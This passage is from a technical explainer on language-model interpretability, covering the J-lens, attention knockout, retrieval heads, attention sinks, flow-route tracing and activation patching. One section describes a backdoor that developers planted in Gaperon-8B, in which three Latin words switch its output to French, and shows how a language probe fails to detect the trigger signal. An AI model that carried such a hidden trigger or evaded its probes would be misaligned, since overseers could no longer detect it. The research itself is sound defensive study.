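Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts most reliably in all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-hop facts and by a large margin on four other sets, including multilingual prompts and order of operations. But when the task was to predict the model's next token, the tuned lens was best and the J-lens was worst through most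 of the network. A lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is therefore very weak evidence that it reveals intermediate steps.

### The J-space

Each token has a J-lens vector at each layer, namely its row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. The readout score for the token is, up to normalisation, the dot product of the activation with this vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can reach any point in the residual stream, and "the space that these vectors span" would simply mean everything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that one can write as

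$$h = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors and $k$ is usually no more than 25. With three J-lens vectors in a plane and $k = 1$, the J-space would be three rays from the origin and would exclude the rest of the plane. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point of this set, found in practice by an approximate search. The choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary.

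### What the readouts show by depth

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they contain abstract concepts that often persist over many positions. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows the difference between the last two stages. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the middle layers gave words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "imagine", and "orange" was the top token over a range of layers. In the final layers the top token was "edly", the rest of the word. When they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, "arithmetic" gave way to "nine" and then "seven", before the same switch to "edly" at the end.

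At around layer 38, the readouts become sharply peaked on a few tokens, and the top token starts to persist from one position to the next. Near layer 92, this persistence falls back, and the lens becomes much better at predicting the next token. These boundaries may be less sharp than they look, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers. The noisy readouts in the first third of the network are also hard to interpret. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could express in words, or they may store such content in a form that one averaged matrix, spanning most of the network, fails to recover.

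Other researchers have divided the layers differently. In 2024 Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and found that models kept most of their accuracy. They proposed four stages: combining tokens into larger units, building features, assembling predictions and sharpening the result. Csordás, Manning and Potts reported in 2025 that in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers' contributions to the residual stream drop sharply near the midpoint, and skipping layers in the second half has less effect on later computation.

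Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the directions on which each layer's correction matrix $A_\ell$ acts most strongly and measured how much these overlapped between neighbouring layers. The overlap rose, stayed nearly level and then fell.

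| Account | Basis for the division | Shares of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | J-lens readouts in Sonnet 4.5 | about 38%, 54% and 8% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions used by tuned lenses, average of eight models | about 20%, 59% and 21% |

Both accounts describe a long middle stage, but in different terms. Lombardo and colleagues describe it as the stage where one candidate for the next token gradually comes to rank above the others. During this stage, the tuned lens went from ranking the final token first at fewer positions to doing so at about 56% of them, while the logit lens stayed at 10% or less. However, a tuned lens can only find candidates for the next token, because that is what it learns to predict. The model could be narrowing down its next token and representing abstract concepts in the same layers.

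The accounts also disagree about what extra layers do. In the eight models, the middle phase grew with the number of layers and the other two hardly grew at all. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in small and large models correspond best at the same relative depth, as if extra layers stretched the whole computation. The evidence for the three phases is correlational, and the boundaries between them come from $A_\ell$ alone. If the offset accounts for most of the lens's effect in early layers of these models, as it does in Sonnet 4.5, the directions in $A_\ell$ may be a poor guide to where the first phase ends. However, a measurement that doesn't involve the lenses fits the division into phases. In nearly all the models, the number of dimensions that the activations effectively occupied rose during the first phase and then levelled off.

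### Intermediate results in a calculation

To observe a computation in progress, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and tracked the ranks of three numbers in the readout at the last position. The model answered correctly.

| Number | Step | Where it reaches the top of the readout |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | around layer 71 |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | about eight layers later |
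| 49 | 42 + 7 | only in the final layers |

None of the three numbers appeared in the first third of the network. They then rose in the lens's ranking together, which may mean only that the model was representing numbers of roughly the right size, and separated at around layer 71. Their order is what the architecture requires if each step uses the previous step's result. The model didn't write down any of the intermediate results. Replacing each number's representation changed the answer only at about the depths where the lens had shown that number, so the lens isn't the only evidence that the readout matches the computation.

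The readout shows results but not the operations that produced them, such as how the model added 4 and 17. A model that splits numbers into single digits would also have no J-lens vector for 21.

### Ambiguous inputs

If something real begins at layer 38, a method that doesn't use the J-lens should detect it too. Gurnee and colleagues looked for it by giving Sonnet 4.5 words that were a blend of two countries. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a weighted mixture of two token embeddings:

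$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At every layer they measured how far the activation $h(\alpha)$ had moved along the line from pure B to pure A:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

$s$ is defined as 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In early layers, $s$ followed the mixture smoothly, so a 60/40 blend stayed a blend. From around layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. Even at the value of $\alpha$ where the input was most ambiguous on average, individual trials in the middle layers mostly ended up near one country or the other.

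This is evidence of a real but gradual change in the network at about that depth. The range of $\alpha$ over which $s$ rose from 10% to 90% shrank steadily between layers 21 and 42. The part of the activation in the J-space settled on one country somewhat earlier than the rest. Blended embeddings don't occur in normal use, so the experiment is better evidence of how the layers process an input than of how the model handles an ambiguous sentence.

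### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by approximating activations as sums of these vectors, adding more until the next one helped less than another random direction would. The median number in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 was about 25. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

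Several vectors in a readout can reflect a single idea. The researchers had the model read lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 of the readout at any layer in the middle band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, and the number didn't grow as the list went on. At a single layer, only one or two were present. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including animals the model had not read yet. The model probably represented the category, which the lens could display only as many separate animals. When the list moved on to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

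How much the model can represent at one position also depends on the task. When it was told to think of citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, it represented both at the same position about as often as chance would predict. When it had to think of citrus fruits and solve $3^2 - 2$, the two rarely shared a position: if one appeared in the top ten, the other did too 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control.

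Probes show that the other 90% or so of the activation also contains much information. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for properties such as programming language and verb tense, and removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. Telling the model to imagine that a JavaScript snippet was Python raised "python" in the J-lens readout but hardly moved the programming-language probe, although real Python code did move it. A sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" ranked far down in the J-lens readout. A concept's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

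### Whether models compute in English

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens and reported that English words often appear in a model's middle layers when it answers in a language other than English. The J-lens shows a similar pattern in Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"), and the readouts in its middle layers included "big", "bigger" and "Chinese". When they swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

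The swap shows that the direction labelled "big" affects the Chinese output, but not that the direction is specifically English. A model could have one representation of bigness for all languages and a separate one for the language of the answer, and a lens would still label the first with some token. Nanda suspects that English tokens have an unfair advantage in the lens's ranking. Words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors, and if the English vectors are a little longer, their scores vary more and they reach the top more often. He still thinks the results as a whole suggest that the model represents things in English by default, but expects Chinese models to use a mixture.

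Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, provides some evidence for that. When it read an English line of verse about a drummer boy, the J-lens readout included 什么意思, roughly "what meaning", followed a little later by "song" or "poem". Nanda and two collaborators found similar Chinese tokens on puns, crossword clues and other unclear English text. These phrases are single tokens in Chinese but not in English. The language of a readout thus depends partly on which language has a single token for the concept, so a readout in Chinese or English doesn't show that the model is translating everything into that language.

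### Replications and biases

Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used only 25 prompts to compute the Jacobians. That should be enough, since 10 prompts had sufficed for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts and typos | Replicated |
| Thinking of a concept on instruction | Moderate success |
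| Bands of layers | Similar, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Two-hop facts | Weak, and swapping in the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact |
| Planning a rhyme, arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and thinks the failures may come from mistakes in the experiments or a weaker model. The two-hop result has another possible explanation. If the vectors for France and Paris are similar, finding or changing "France" may partly amount to finding or changing "Paris". Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Sonnet 4.5 and found that the intermediate fact took effect earlier than the answer, which is evidence against this explanation in that model. The three-step calculation, the most striking readout, still lacks an independent replication in this comparison.

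The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. In the small version, it ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers compared, and in the medium version, with 355 million parameters, it did so at 22 of 23. Fitting the J-lens for the small version on more text made no real difference. Its poor next-token predictions are not surprising, because it was also the worst predictor of the next token in Sonnet 4.5. Its worse predictions of tokens further ahead are harder to explain, because the averaging is supposed to capture those tokens. The comparison didn't include prompts with a known intermediate concept, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens works for its main purpose in such small models.

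The GPT-2 results also show that a ranking can be misleading. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector to every activation, which gives each token a constant bonus regardless of the activation. This bonus correlates with how common the token is, at about 0.66, so both lenses give common tokens an advantage. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrices made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only by producing commas, spaces and other filler. Across 60 prompts it had only nine different top tokens. Many newer models use a normalisation without this fixed vector, though differences in the length of token vectors could still favour some tokens.

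### Longer words and later variants

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's activations at that point. If $\mu_w$ is this average, $\mu$ the mean over all words and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, the vector for the word is

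$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The template lens recovered intermediate concepts about equally well whether they were one token long or four, while the J-lens got much worse as they got longer. But because it learns from situations in which the model is about to say the word, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

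Even with longer words, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate, and some readouts make no sense.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens tries to reduce the noise. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster, and combines the results:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

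The J++ lens gives small or negative weights to clusters whose readouts are incoherent. It also computes the derivatives in a way that stops noise from building up through the layers. These changes improve the readouts, but fitting the weights requires tasks with known intermediate steps. The J-lens needs no such labels, so it recovers intermediate steps without being trained to do so. Recovering a step with the J++ lens is weaker evidence on tasks like those used to fit its weights.

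*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes the U-lens, which is designed to detect uncertainty. For each of four types of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence, it averages the J-lens vectors for words that express doubt and subtracts the average for words that express certainty, which removes what the two groups have in common. Comparing each token's activation with the resulting directions gives a map of where in its reasoning a model represents doubt. On four benchmarks and three reasoning models, a score based on this map predicted wrong answers better than established methods did. That result isn't due to the lens alone, because the score multiplies the lens reading by an older measure of uncertainty, the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

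## Tracing routes between token positions

A probe or lens can find information in a vector without showing which position it came from. Only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer, so the attention map is a natural place to look. It displays a head's attention weights as a grid, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to. Even if a head at "plays" puts most of its weight on "Jordan", the weight alone doesn't establish that the model has moved information about Jordan to "plays".

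### Attention weights and the information they move

A head adds to position $i$ a weighted sum of transformed vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} f(h_j)$, where $f(h_j) = W_O W_V h_j$ is what its OV circuit makes of the vector at position $j$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of each term instead of its weight:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(h_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(h_j) \rVert$$

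The two measures can rank positions in opposite orders. Suppose a head at "plays" attends to three positions:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Length of what the head adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "Jordan" | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| "plays" | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

On the attention map the start marker dominates, but most of what the head writes comes from "Jordan".

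Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern when they ran BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Many heads gave large weights to the marker that separates paragraphs, but its transformed vectors were short. For that marker, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but the weights showed no such trend.

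Even a long vector may make no difference if it repeats something already in the residual stream, if another head writes its negative, or if no later layer reads it. The vector at a position can also contain information about more than the word there. By the middle layers, the vector at "plays" may contain facts about Jordan, so a head that attends to "plays" could be collecting those.

### Whether attention explains an output

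Researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before most of them worked on transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer on text classification, question answering and inference. They first compared the attention weights with the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each word would alter the prediction. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the words in the same order.

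Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Weights that emphasised "was" gave the same score of 0.01, so they concluded that neither set could explain the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but not this second argument. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Also, when a classifier reduces a 179-token review to one number, many weightings will give the same number, so finding another explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

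Their own tests showed that the learned weights contained useful information, at least on some tasks. On two news datasets, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, which makes those datasets poor test cases. On other datasets, they passed the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. This network identified diabetes from hospital records with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.753 using the learned weights and 0.404 using equal ones. Weights from a model trained to attend differently gave 0.503. For anaemia, however, those alternative weights did as well as the originals.

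Both sides can be right, because attention weights can give some information about which words matter without showing why a model gave a particular output. Neither paper tested transformers, but one of Jain and Wallace's results suggests that the problem is at least as serious in them. The correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in networks that didn't mix neighbouring words before the attention layer, whereas a transformer mixes positions again at every layer.

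*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post from June 2026, gives a small transformer example in which the model had to read one bit from a numbered memory cell. Flipping the bit in the right cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping the bit in any other cell changed it about 0.5% of the time. But when the memory was large, the attention maps mostly failed to show the model attending to the right cell.

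### Attention knockout

A more direct test is to block a route and observe what happens to the output. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this attention knockout. To stop position $i$ from reading position $j$, they set the score that each head computes for the pair to minus infinity before the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{ij} = 0$$

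In the hand-computed example from the first section, blocking "plays" from attending to "Jordan" would cancel the head's whole effect.

In a real model, the same information may cross in several layers, so blocking one layer may have little effect. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a window of neighbouring layers at a time. Information may still have crossed in a layer before the window, or it may travel through a third position. Knockout also changes more than the blocked route, because the softmax gives the lost weight to the remaining positions. A large drop in the right answer's probability is good evidence that the direct route matters in those layers, but a small drop is weak evidence that it doesn't.

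### How a model recalls a single fact

Geva and colleagues used knockout to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and kept only those the model completed correctly.

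Blocking information flow from the subject's tokens to the final position in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the flow from the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation's effect still peaked earlier than the subject's when the relation came first in the sentence. Further experiments led to a three-step account.

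**Facts about the subject accumulate at its last token.** The researchers applied the logit lens to this position and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Joe Montana, the readout included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although the prompt up to that point contained no question about him. The facts came mostly from early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at this position in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

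Information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject. The vectors for the relation are ready very early. Replacing them with their versions from the first few layers did little harm, whereas doing the same to the subject's vectors cut successful extraction by up to half.

**Attention heads extract the attribute.** In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer was the top token in the combined output that at least one layer's attention heads wrote to the final position. This fell to 30.2% when the final position couldn't attend to the subject. The answer's average rank in the subject's own readout was about 1,000, so the heads weren't just copying the most prominent fact. In 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's OV circuit linked the subject directly to the answer, so some factual knowledge seems to be in attention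 weights as well as in MLPs.

The first and third steps rely on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers, but the knockout results don't depend on it. The account also leaves out nearly a third of the prompts, and both models are old. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. The position where facts gather may therefore vary less across models than the component that supplies them.

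### Label words that collect information from examples

A similar pattern appears when a prompt teaches a task by example. In a prompt that lists film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", the causal mask lets each label attend to the whole review before it. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed that labels collect information from their examples in early layers, and that the final position takes information from the labels in later layers.

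They tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four classification tasks, usually with one example per class. They estimated the importance of each link between positions by multiplying its attention weight by the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Links from the example text to the labels were strong in early layers, and links from the labels to the final position dominated later.

The researchers then blocked the labels from attending to earlier text, which changed the models' answers substantially when done in the first five layers. Blocking the labels in the last five layers, or blocking the same number of other words, made almost no difference. In later layers, the final position's attention to each label also predicted the answer, with an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

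If the labels hold what the model needs, one should be able to keep only their vectors and discard the rest of the examples. Wang and colleagues stored these vectors from every layer, along with those of formatting words such as "Review:", and deleted everything else.

| What the model keeps from the examples | Accuracy, GPT2-XL | Accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Vectors of labels and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
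| Text of labels and formatting only | 38.8% | 40.8% |
| Vectors of formatting and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 41.7% | 52.3% |

The gap between the second and third rows shows that the labels' vectors contain more than the words themselves. The last row weakens the claim that labels are special, because the best random choice of other words came close in GPT-J. But GPT-J gave the same answer as with the full prompt 89% of the time with the labels' vectors, and 71% of the time with the best random choice. The experiments covered only classification, and accuracy was low even with complete prompts. They don't show whether larger models rely on labels as heavily, or what happens in tasks with no single label word.

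### Heads that retrieve text from long prompts

To predict the next token at the final position, a model sometimes needs information from a few words among tens of thousands. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that retrieve it. They inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco.

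A head counts as copying a token when the model generates that token while the head gives its largest weight to the same token in the hidden sentence. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, its retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In models from four families, only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45–73% scored exactly zero. Fine-tuned and long-context versions used nearly the same heads as the models they came from, with correlations above 0.8, so training for long texts seems to reuse existing heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same copying rule to detect retrieval heads.

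The score is based on attention weights, so it needs to be checked with an intervention. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of all heads, every model's score on the retrieval test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads lowered the scores much less. The models still wrote fluently but made up answers, such as going to the beach. When only the strongest heads were switched off, the models often recovered part of the sentence, such as the sandwich but not the park.

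In Mistral-7B-Instruct, switching off retrieval heads also hurt ordinary tasks, lowering F1 on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It impaired step-by-step reasoning as well, but hardly affected answers the model gave directly from memory. Such reasoning apparently depends on these heads because the model has to keep referring back to the question and its earlier steps. The retrieval score only detects word-for-word copying, so a head that retrieves meaning for the model to paraphrase would score zero.

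### Attention sinks

Wu and colleagues also found that when a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. Many heads attend to this token even when it is irrelevant to the task, and such a token is called an attention sink.

One explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so a head with no relevant position to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Suppose a sink scores 10 and 1,000 other positions each score 0. The sink gets 96% of the weight, and if the sink's transformed vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. If one of the other positions matches and scores 13, that position gets 95% of the weight and the head becomes active. Without the sink, the head would add an average of 1,000 irrelevant vectors whenever it found no match.

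The first token is convenient for this purpose because every later position can attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. If the prompt begins with a fixed start marker, that vector is always the same.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for BERT's separator are short, which supports the idea that a head can add almost nothing by attending to a sink. They also report that, in earlier work by Clark and colleagues, changing the attention weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. But BERT has no causal mask, so these results explain why heads need a sink, not why the sink is the first token.

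A sink can also form later in the text. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found that in Meta's open model Llama 2 7B, the first full stop in a text acts much like the start marker. The vector at that position passes through most layers nearly unchanged, even when the full stop doesn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Cancedda (2024) suggested that an early MLP may cause this by writing to a particular part of the residual stream, which marks the position as a sink.

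### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita found the unusual full stops with a method that traces a prediction backwards without blocking anything. It first splits the final vector at the last position into the terms that the model added together. It keeps the important terms, moves to the positions and layers they came from, and repeats the process until it reaches the input. The result is a graph of the main routes for that prediction.

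A term is important if it is close to the sum. For $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the method computes

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

and divides by the total over all terms. The subscript 1 means adding up the absolute values of the entries. Take $y = (3, 1)$, made up of $(4, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so the importances are 67%, 33% and 0%.

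This method requires only one run of the model. It took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method that replaces activations one at a time. It also works on any text, while replacement methods usually need a carefully designed pair of prompts.

Ferrando and Voita tested their route-tracing method in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". The routes contained most of the attention heads that researchers had previously identified through interventions, along with some that are useful in almost any sentence. These general heads dropped out of the results when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for similar sentences with three different names. In Llama 2 7B, heads that attend to the previous token, or that join fragments of a word, were among the most important in their layers. The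 most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary web text.

The method treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows what a head copied but not why the head attended there, which depends on the QK circuit. It also treats each MLP as a single block. In the example above, the term $(-1, 0)$ gets no importance, although removing it would change the sum. A head that suppresses a wrong answer could disappear from the graph for the same reason. Importance measures how close a term is to the sum at one step, not how much it affects the output, so the routes are better for choosing where to intervene than for replacing interventions.

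*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into an interactive program. It shows each head's attention map next to a map of its contributions, so a user can see when a large attention weight contributes little.

### Broadcast across depth and positions

The studies described so far follow particular pieces of information. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked instead whether a model passes on some kinds of information more widely than others. They compared J-lens vectors, which represent concepts that the model could put into words, with other directions in the residual stream.

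To study movement through the layers, researchers fed a vector of length 1 to the next layer's MLP and divided the length of the output by the typical length for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio, called the gain, was about 1 in the early layers, about 10 in the middle layers, and lower again near the end. For the directions that individual neurons write to, it stayed near 1 throughout. The measurement is approximate because an MLP normally receives a full activation rather than one isolated direction.

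To trace movement between positions, one study looked for attention heads whose OV circuits amplify J-lens vectors and keep them recognisable, so that the vector for "spider" comes out closer to "spider" than to other words. It called the top 1% of heads in the middle layers broadcast heads. The control directions, which included the same J-lens vectors randomly rotated, had no comparably distinct group of heads.

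| After switching off | Top 25 J-lens tokens that remain, most affected layers | Next-token predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast heads | 67% | 5% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 86% | 2% |

The result in the first column is partly expected, because the researchers chose the heads for how well they carry J-lens vectors. A test of behaviour is more informative. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time. Switching off the broadcast heads reduced this to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it. The broadcast heads therefore matter for at least one task that requires the model to access its own intermediate states, though they have little effect on most next-token predictions.

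### A trigger that no single head carries

Important information can also travel in a form that has little to do with its meaning. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French.

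The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored the original vector at the last position, layer by layer. The preference for French returned gradually between layers 3 and 7 of 32, so the last position collects the trigger in those layers. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20–25%. Because the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the last position was also the trigger's last token. That token gathered information much as a subject's last token does in factual recall, although here attention did the gathering. Most reorderings of the three words still worked at least 96% of the time, which suggests that the heads first assemble each word and then combine the words almost regardless of order.

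After layer 7, the signal stayed at the last position. Probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the vector there as English through most of the middle and later layers, yet corrupting that vector at any layer stopped the switch. The MLP in the last layer then produced about 62% of the effect on the output. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the normal direction for French, but the evidence is weak because they found no stable French direction in many of those layers. The interventions show that a language probe can miss a signal that later determines the output language.

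### Which inputs an answer uses

Software that calls a language model often needs to know which parts of the prompt affected the answer, for example to track untrusted data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, try to work this out from attention weights, and prove what such weights can and can't establish. For a small change to the normalised vector $\hat h_j$ at an earlier position, a head's output $o_i$ changes according to

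$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial \hat h_j} = a_{ij}\,W_O\left[W_V + \frac{(v_j-\bar v_i)\,q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right]$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of the values. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the value at $j$, and the second is the effect of changing its key. Both are multiplied by $a_{ij}$, so if the weight is zero, a small change at $j$ has no first-order effect through that head.

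A head can attend heavily to a position and write nothing, so a large attention weight doesn't show that the position affected the output. A position with a tiny weight can still have influence, because a different input there could raise the weight. Suppose an input is either −1 or 1, and a head gives it an attention score of 20 times its value, while a sink position scores 0. The input gets about two billionths of the weight at −1, but changing it to 1 gives it nearly all the weight and can reverse the answer.

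Other methods can also miss important inputs. Gradients of the output's log-probability shrink towards zero when the model is almost certain of its answer, even if the input determined that answer. Deleting an input has no effect if the prompt contains another copy of it.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to learn which attention heads' weights indicate that the model used an input. They tested it on software from 2,103 groups of related code repositories that it had not seen in training, and it was more accurate than seven existing methods. With its threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it ruled out 44–66% of those that didn't. On duplicated content, its AUC for separating used from unused inputs was at least 0.99, compared with 0.54–0.69 for deletion. Weighting attention by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed,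 didn't improve the results on Qwen3-8B.

No influential input in the data had a near-zero attention weight. In Qwen3-8B, at least 11 heads gave a weight of 0.01 or more to each of the 11,746 inputs that affected an answer. Direct attention from the answer to the input accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of deleting that input. These guarantees don't fully apply to hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with layers that keep a running state. In those layers, an input can erase what earlier tokens stored and so change the answer without any head attending to that input.

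## Replacing and removing activations to find what an answer depends on

Attention knockout can show that an answer depends on a route between two positions, but not which information on that route matters. To find out, researchers use activation patching, which some papers call causal tracing or interchange intervention. They replace an activation with the corresponding one from a different prompt. If an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum makes the model answer "Rome" to a question about the Eiffel Tower, that activation carries information about the place and later layers use it.

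### Patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the altered run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the altered prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the stored one from the clean run. Later layers continue from there as usual.

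The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. The usual score is based on the difference between the logits of the two answers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

Suppose the three runs give these logits:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Altered | 4 | 10 | −6 |
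| Patched | 7 | 8 | −1 |

The recovery is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5. The model still outputs "Rome", but the patch has closed half the gap between the two runs. Zhang and Nanda prefer this score to the probability of "Paris". That probability is already near zero in the altered run and can hardly fall further, so a researcher using it can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

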